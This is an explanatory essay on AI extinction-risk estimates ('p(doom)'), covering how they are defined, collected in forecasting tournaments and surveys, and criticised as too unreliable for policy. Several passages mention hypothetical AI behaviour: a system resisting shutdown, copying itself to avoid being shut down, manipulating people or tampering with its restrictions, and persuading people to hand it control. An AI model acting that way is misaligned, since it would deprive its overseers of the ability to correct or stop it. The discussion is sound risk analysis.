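# What forms of extinction-risk estimate can inform AI policy decisions

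## What an extinction-risk estimate says and what a decision needs

An extinction-risk estimate for artificial intelligence is a probability that AI will cause the death of all humans, or a disaster the speaker considers comparably bad. Researchers, company heads and commentators usually state it as a single percentage, called p(doom). Their estimates range from zero to nearly 100%. Governments, funders and companies now encounter these percentages in debates over whether to regulate AI, pay for safety research or stop the most advanced work. How useful the percentage is to them depends on which outcome it refers to and which options they are choosing between.

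Extinction-risk estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Much of its force came from the agreement of Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger added a number, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

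The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term p(doom), in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He used it sceptically, asking why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) in the past. The term was an in-joke for years. According to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the term, it became prominent in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI.

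### The parts of a complete estimate

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed several things people mean by "p(doom)". It can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the probability that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental work), or shortly after superintelligence (a system far beyond any person). King added that it can mean "Like 10 other things".

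He labelled the post speculation, but this part doesn't depend on data, because each version of the estimate involves a different dispute. Someone who gives a low number for the next ten years may just doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can become AGI. Someone who gives a low number for the period after superintelligence must think that aligning such a system is manageable. These two people could compare percentages at length without learning each other's reasons.

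To be understood, a speaker has to fix five things: the outcome, the deadline, the cause, the conditions, and whose judgement the number reports.

The definition of the outcome causes the most trouble. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A commenter under King's post illustrated the confusion with an invented conversation. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, by which she means that humans will probably lose control of their future. Bob thinks that loss of control is 95% likely, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice then wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

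The time frame of a risk estimate can easily change when others report it. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger wrote about the next ten years. Axios combined the two and opened its report with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, the risk in the first four years would be about 4%.

GDN Online observed that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Gaydio quoted him as saying that the risk from present models is low, and his worry is AI that builds a smarter version of itself. Other people's estimates also cover humans who use AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and some include nuclear war. The mix of causes matters to a legislator because controls on the sale of synthetic DNA would help against engineered pandemics but do very little about a system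 that resists being shut down.

Speakers most often leave out the conditions on their estimates, especially what they assume everyone else will do about the danger. Maxwell (2026) opened *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* by saying that Hubinger saw a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post has no such words. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, did state what response he assumed. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. A government that took his optimism as a reason to relax would undermine the response that his optimism depends on.

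An expert's estimate may reflect only their own judgement, or it may also take account of other people's views. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, gave over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after allowing for the views of others. Averaging estimates of the second kind across many experts counts the same opinions several times, because each expert has already moved towards the rest.

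Dario Amodei's estimate is the hardest of the well-known ones to interpret. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as being about AI destroying humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took his answer to also cover threats to societal systems and badly misused AI, and reported that he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". Those figures leave no probability for outcomes in between, which suggests that he was loosely dividing the possibilities in two rather than estimating the odds of extinction.

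The table lists these numbers and one from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026.

| Speaker | Number | Outcome | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | all humans die | ten years | none stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none stated |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | none reported | none reported |
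| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | ten years after powerful AI | someone builds powerful AI |

Christiano's entry is the most complete, and it shows how much an estimate depends on its wording. Alongside the 50%, he gave about 20% for a takeover by AI systems. A newspaper could report either figure as his p(doom), but the 50% figure is the one that spread.

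King concluded that people worried about AI should drop the term, partly because it is ambiguous. He also thought it was unpersuasive, because most listeners find explicit probabilities odd, and when a speaker attaches one to an already strange claim, they reject both the number and the claim. Hubinger's bare ">10%" in September 2026 is some evidence against that view. It did more to bring the subject to legislators' attention than years of careful prose, though many readers dismissed it as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

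*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking people what they believe is a good way to start asking why they believe it, and that in such a conversation it doesn't matter whether the number is well calibrated. That seems right about conversations, but it implies that the useful part is the reasoning behind the number, which a minister who receives only the number doesn't get.

### Frequency, credence and condition

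Even a fully specified percentage can be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is a count of how often something happened among many similar cases. In 1662, for example, the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could check his figure. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with Graunt's tables because there is no record of past human extinctions to count. Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability.

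The distinction explains some of the public alarm. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios pointed out that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas air passengers are used to risks that engineers have estimated from millions of flights. The comparison still has some force, because a passenger who heard a sincere 10% from the person in charge of safety would be foolish to board merely because no one had counted crashes. But the passenger has an obvious choice of whether to fly, and the 10% is the risk of flying, whereas Hubinger's number is not tied to any particular choice.

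Credences do have to obey the rules of probability, which helps a little in comparing people's estimates. An event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it. So anyone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% must also put the chance of extinction this century above 10%, and likewise the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Hubinger's estimate is lower than Amodei's but may well be the graver claim, because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years.

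Conditional probability is the tool for handling the "ifs". The probability of doom given superintelligence, written P(D | S), is the chance of doom in just those futures where superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is the only route to doom, then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S).

Suppose one adviser thinks superintelligence is 80% likely within ten years and 12.5% likely to kill everyone if it comes. A second thinks it is only 12.5% likely to come in that time, but 80% likely to kill everyone if it does. Both have a p(doom) of exactly 10%. Suppose also that governments could adopt a rule to halt development once superintelligence is clearly in sight, and that the halt would work. On the first adviser's estimates, the world would very probably have to bear the burden of a halt, which would remove a 12.5% risk of extinction. On the second's, a halt would probably never be triggered, but if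 it were, it would remove an 80% risk. The second adviser therefore has a much stronger reason to support the rule, which no one could tell from the 10% figure alone.

The same arithmetic shows the effect Maxwell's added phrase would have. If the risk is 10% without proper safeguards and 2% with them, and there is a 50% chance of having them, the overall risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. A reader who takes the 10% as the overall risk overstates the danger by two-thirds and misses the more useful fact that safeguards would cut the risk by four-fifths.

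Christiano stated a conditional risk without giving a number. He wrote in September 2026 that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to permanently lose control of it. A government could try to change whether superintelligence is built and how robust alignment is by then.

### Expected loss

A probability alone gives no idea of how much is at stake. The usual way to bring the stakes in is the expected loss, the average of the possible losses with each weighted by its probability. For a single harmful event E and a loss L that only E can bring about,

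E[L] = P(E) × E[L given E].

(Here, E on its own is the event, and E[ ] means "the average of".) In words, the expected loss is the chance of the event times the average loss if it happens. A cyberattack with a 2% chance of happening and an average cost of $300 billion has an expected loss of $6 billion, as does a disaster with a 0.02% chance and an average cost of $30 trillion.

The loss from extinction is so large that even quite low probabilities matter. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% still amounts to eight million. The figures are far larger if we also count the people who would otherwise have been born later, but whether to count them is a value judgement that forecasters can't make for us.

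The formula also shows why a vaguely defined outcome is a bigger problem than it first appears. Suppose, for illustration, that the "really, really badly" in Amodei's 25% estimate means extinction in one case out of ten and otherwise a disaster that kills ten million. The expected loss is then about 200 million lives. If it means extinction in one case out of a hundred, the expected loss is about 22 million, roughly a ninth as much, although the probability of things going "really, really badly" is still 25%.

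### Four kinds of decision

People quote p(doom) in support of very different decisions, and these need different things from an estimate.

Setting priorities requires the least precision from an extinction-risk estimate. A foundation that compares AI with pandemics or nuclear war mainly needs to know which dangers are large, so rough figures can be enough if they all cover the same outcome and deadline. Cosmos Institute notes in an essay that the funder Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. The essay objects that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability. That is true, but somebody still decided that pandemics deserved more money than asteroids, and a rough sense of likelihood surely informed that decision.

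Decisions about funding research are harder, because money may do little to reduce even a large risk. The funder needs to know how much another $100 million would lower the risk, and how it would do so. A very high p(doom) can even be a reason to reject the grant, if the person who holds it thinks the research has no chance of working in time.

Well-known estimates of extinction risk are almost useless for deciding whether to restrict the release of a particular model, because the regulator must judge one system over a period of months. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10% but considered the risk from present models low, and the two views are consistent. A regulator who cited his 10% to block a current model would be contradicting his opinion of that model. According to Maxwell's summary, Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 also found a low risk of catastrophe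 from AI that does research on its own, though with less confidence than before.

Deciding whether to halt development requires the most information. Policymakers need to estimate the risk if work continues and the risk if a halt comes into force, allowing for developers who ignore the halt. Coxon said that Anthropic keeps racing because it fears that others would build superintelligence less responsibly. If that fear is justified, a halt that binds only the careful companies might leave the risk unchanged or raise it. Policymakers also need to weigh any reduction in risk against the benefits that a halt would delay, such as new medicines.

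The last three of these decisions depend on how much the chance of extinction differs between two futures. A policy that lowers it from 10% to 9% prevents 80 million expected deaths, and so does one that lowers it from 2% to 1%. If both policies cost the same, someone with a p(doom) of 10% has as much reason to adopt the first as someone with a p(doom) of 2% has to adopt the second.

By September 2026, Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, had called for a multinational treaty on AI in a letter that cited Hubinger. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the US House of Representatives was considering a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Supporters of all three proposals could quote the same "over 10%" estimate, and so could someone who thought all three would make matters worse. The estimate would help a legislator choose among them only if that legislator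 would choose differently at some other value, such as 1% or 40%. More elaborate estimates, with ranges, conditions, chains of steps or whole curves of possible losses, would also help only if they could change the choice between two policies.

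## How single-number estimates are collected and how far they disagree

Most of the famous p(doom) figures began as answers to an interviewer or posts on social media, and the speaker had little at stake in getting the number right. To get better estimates, some researchers have paid small groups to debate their estimates for months, and others have sent the same question to thousands of people who work on AI. These figures have clearer definitions and deadlines, but they still differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

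### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. All participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. Each team wrote up its members' arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

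Rewarding accuracy was harder, because in 2022 the institute could not check forecasts about 2100, and it could pay no one if humanity died out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. Participants gave their own forecast, then guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say. If the experts' median turned out to be 3%, someone who had guessed 4% would score better than someone who had guessed 15%, whatever either believed about extinction.

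Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gave these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

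The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' median implies 240 million expected deaths, compared with 30 million for the superforecasters' median.

The "eight times" figure is rough because only 29 AI experts answered the question. The 95% confidence interval is 0.49% to 10% for their median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median. These intervals show how far each median might have moved if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind, not how widely the individuals disagreed.

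The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

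Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Former participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for replies from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. By the time they replied, he had forgotten his own reasoning.

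The people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This does not show that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had discussed forecasts with each other for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts about 2100.

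The eightfold gap would hardly have mattered to a foundation deciding which threat to fund first. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks.

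### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

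The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that small drop overstates the effect of the sceptics' arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

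The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most people do, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of comfortable humans would not qualify. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's summary, wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone with his views could look moderate in this study but pessimistic in a survey that also asked about loss of control.

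Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

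The report gives an example that shows why even a good crux does so little. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

which is where she began. It has to be, because if she expected the news to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. So the event could change her mind dramatically, but she will most likely end up less than five points from where she started.

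Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40%. Severe harm included a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being as well as existential catastrophe, so the two groups may have had different disasters in mind.

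They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points, neither of which a forecaster can check by 2030. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

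Some sceptics nevertheless wanted governments to act. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. By that reasoning, most of the dispute would be irrelevant to a legislator, but both sceptics were discussing risks of at least 1%, and the typical sceptic's estimate was about an eighth of that.

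### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys many more people and requires much less work from each. Its 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at either of two leading AI conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. Its next survey, in October 2023, covered six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.

Response rates that low could seriously bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for such a bias and found none large enough to affect the results much. They had paid participants and kept the invitations vague about the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so activists probably did not dominate the survey,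 but most of the estimates came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 of its survey respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Reporting the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the headline figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares researchers' answers with those of AI models, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

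A second random group of respondents got a narrower question, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. The narrower question should not have the higher median, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But mentioning a mechanism seems to have doubled the median, perhaps because it gave respondents something definite to picture. A third group got the general question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

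Question format can change estimates far more than this among people with less practice. In a separate poll of college graduates, the tournament's organisers found that estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they asked. Respondents who first saw examples of long odds gave much lower answers. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities every day.

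Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees of a Harvard event on the subject, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study of 272 experts, can't be used to update the researchers' figure because it counted a million deaths as catastrophic.

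### What track records show

If one group has been better at predicting AI progress, policymakers might reasonably give its estimate of extinction risk more weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd reckons that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

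Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems appeared in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

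Todd is not neutral, since he argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and had made his own forecasts on several of the questions he checked. Most forecasters were also right to expect little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. But the tournament's own results also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions that have resolved so far. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. Regulators who need to know when a dangerous ability will arrive therefore have good reason to plan for earlier dates than the superforecasters give.

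It is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' view of extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were less accurate on green technology. For instance, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. One possible explanation is that the experts expected all technology to advance quickly and happened to be right about AI. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

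A forecast of catastrophe depends on more than a forecast of progress. Superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their median was 1%. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their median would still be half of what the experts gave before making that assumption. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either. Faster progress could raise the danger by leaving less time for safety research. It could also frighten governments into acting sooner, and the three concerned participants who credited the reaction to GPT-4 seem to have hoped for this.

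The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are only loosely connected to their forecasts of how likely it is to go badly. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes from such machines fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

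More questions from both of the institute's projects will resolve in 2030, showing who was better at predicting the AI of that year. Humanity's survival until then will barely help in choosing between the groups, because both think it nearly certain. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.9999% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by 2030, and the experts' implies 99.98%. If humanity survives, someone who initially thought each group equally likely to be right would raise the superforecasters' chance from 50% to 50.005%.

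## The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should set aside all of these estimates, the superforecasters' as well as the experts'. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it with a record of similar events, a theory from which the number follows, or a history of good judgement, but that forecasters of AI extinction can offer none of these. They add that the published estimates are probably too high, and that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

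### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar, called the reference class, might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, unprecedented in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it, and we can't learn either from these reference classes.

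Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is far more worried about AI but has the same complaint about reference classes. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines someone arguing that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and survived them all, so the risk from a new one is about 0%. An opponent answers that on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one and wiped it out, so the risk is about 100%. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Choosing between the two classes requires an argument about what AI will be like, and once people have that argument, the count of past cases adds very little.

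Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She objects that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class. She cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern US election from the results before 1804. Acton thought people should try anyway, because they learn something from asking how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. That is a good reason to do the exercise, but it gives a minister no reason to trust the resulting number. Hickman says the details of the p(doom) figures matter less than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe.

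Asteroid impact is the one exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow to their scepticism about extinction estimates. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but physics connects large impacts to the small ones that people see often. Asteroids collide and break into smaller, more numerous pieces, which produces a regular relation between size and frequency. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) describes one pattern that covers 13 orders of magnitude in energy. Rocks a few metres across explode in the atmosphere several times a year. An asteroid the size of the 20-metre Chelyabinsk meteor of 2013 arrives about every 50 years, and one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs arrives about every hundred million years.

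Different methods give similar estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. According to *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids near Earth, an object over 140 metres across hits about every 20,000 years (a yearly chance of about 5 in 100,000), and one over a kilometre about every 640,000. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a semester project in which six undergraduates simulated five million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which implies a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000 for objects over 140 metres. One hit more or fewer would have changed that estimate to 12 or 6 in 100,000. Published estimates since 1941 range from 1 to 50 in 100,000, and the three since 2021 range from 4 to 9.

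Astronomers can also use observations to find errors in their estimates. *NEOMOD 3* implies that a 10-metre object should hit Earth every 40 years, but observed fireballs suggest one every ten years. The paper describes this as a problem and lists possible causes. Someone whose estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is four times too low will never have observations like these to reveal the error.

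Asteroid estimates are much less reliable for deaths than for impacts. Boslough reports that the first quantitative assessment, in 1994, could only place the size threshold for a global catastrophe between 0.5 and 3 kilometres, and assumed that an impact above it would kill a quarter of humanity. On *NEOMOD 3*'s rates, impacts over 0.5 kilometres are roughly 50 times as frequent as impacts over 3 kilometres. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that we have no reliable data on whether humanity would deflect an asteroid. So the reliable part of an asteroid estimate is the astronomy, and AI risk has no equivalent.

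A long record of past events can't support a reliable extinction estimate without a theory to justify extrapolating from it. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls fit a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. titotal extended the curve to the death of all humanity and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the estimate very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would fall by a factor of a thousand or more.

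### Whether anyone could test the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could appear one day, though they don't expect it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give reasons why it may not. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme by a powerful enough AI, would lead to human extinction. They ask how anyone could find out whether the hypothesis is true, and take no position on it themselves.

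Running a direct experiment would be irresponsible without already being confident that the hypothesis is false. Less direct experiments usually involve building more powerful AI, which would add to the danger if there is one. That leaves theory, so they ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to be informative. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that dispute, however accurate it is in other ways.

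A model of AI extinction has to meet several conditions of this kind:

- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be simple labels in the model, because the argument depends on their being hard to specify.
- The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings for resources.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way round its restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers didn't know about.

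To prove anything with a model, experts would also need to work out the AI's best strategy in it. The real world meets every condition on the list but is far too complicated for them to do this, and the toy problems mathematicians can solve leave out most of the conditions. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the risk is real.

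"Might" is appropriate because they consider only one argument, about accidents with an AI that can optimise without limit, and such an AI may never exist. They also accept that the problem could be split into smaller ones that researchers can study separately. Evaluators already do some of this by testing whether current models can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But in the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, even answering a question of that kind was expected to close barely a twentieth of the gap between two opponents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that when nobody can estimate the final probability precisely, researchers can still pursue the more modest aim of asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment and which interventions would help under a range of plausible conditions.

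### Judgement without a model

Forecasters who have neither a record nor a theory to work from must rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The written rationales did not reassure Narayanan and Kapoor. Participants speculated that AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or leave Earth alone and look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think forecasters are better placed to do it than anyone else.

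Alexander has often defended probabilities for one-off events. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, written before the essay appeared, he compares a fair coin with one known to be biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% for both, even though more is known about the fair coin. He argues that a probability expresses how likely an outcome is, and that people can ask separately how much evidence supports it. He also points to Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better than one who guessed.

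Narayanan and Kapoor cite this post and largely agree with it. They accept that a unique event can have a probability but object that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of AI extinction. Alexander's best example supports this objection. People trust Samotsvety's 17% because the team has made many forecasts that someone has checked, and nobody can build such a record for extinction. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics, but still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

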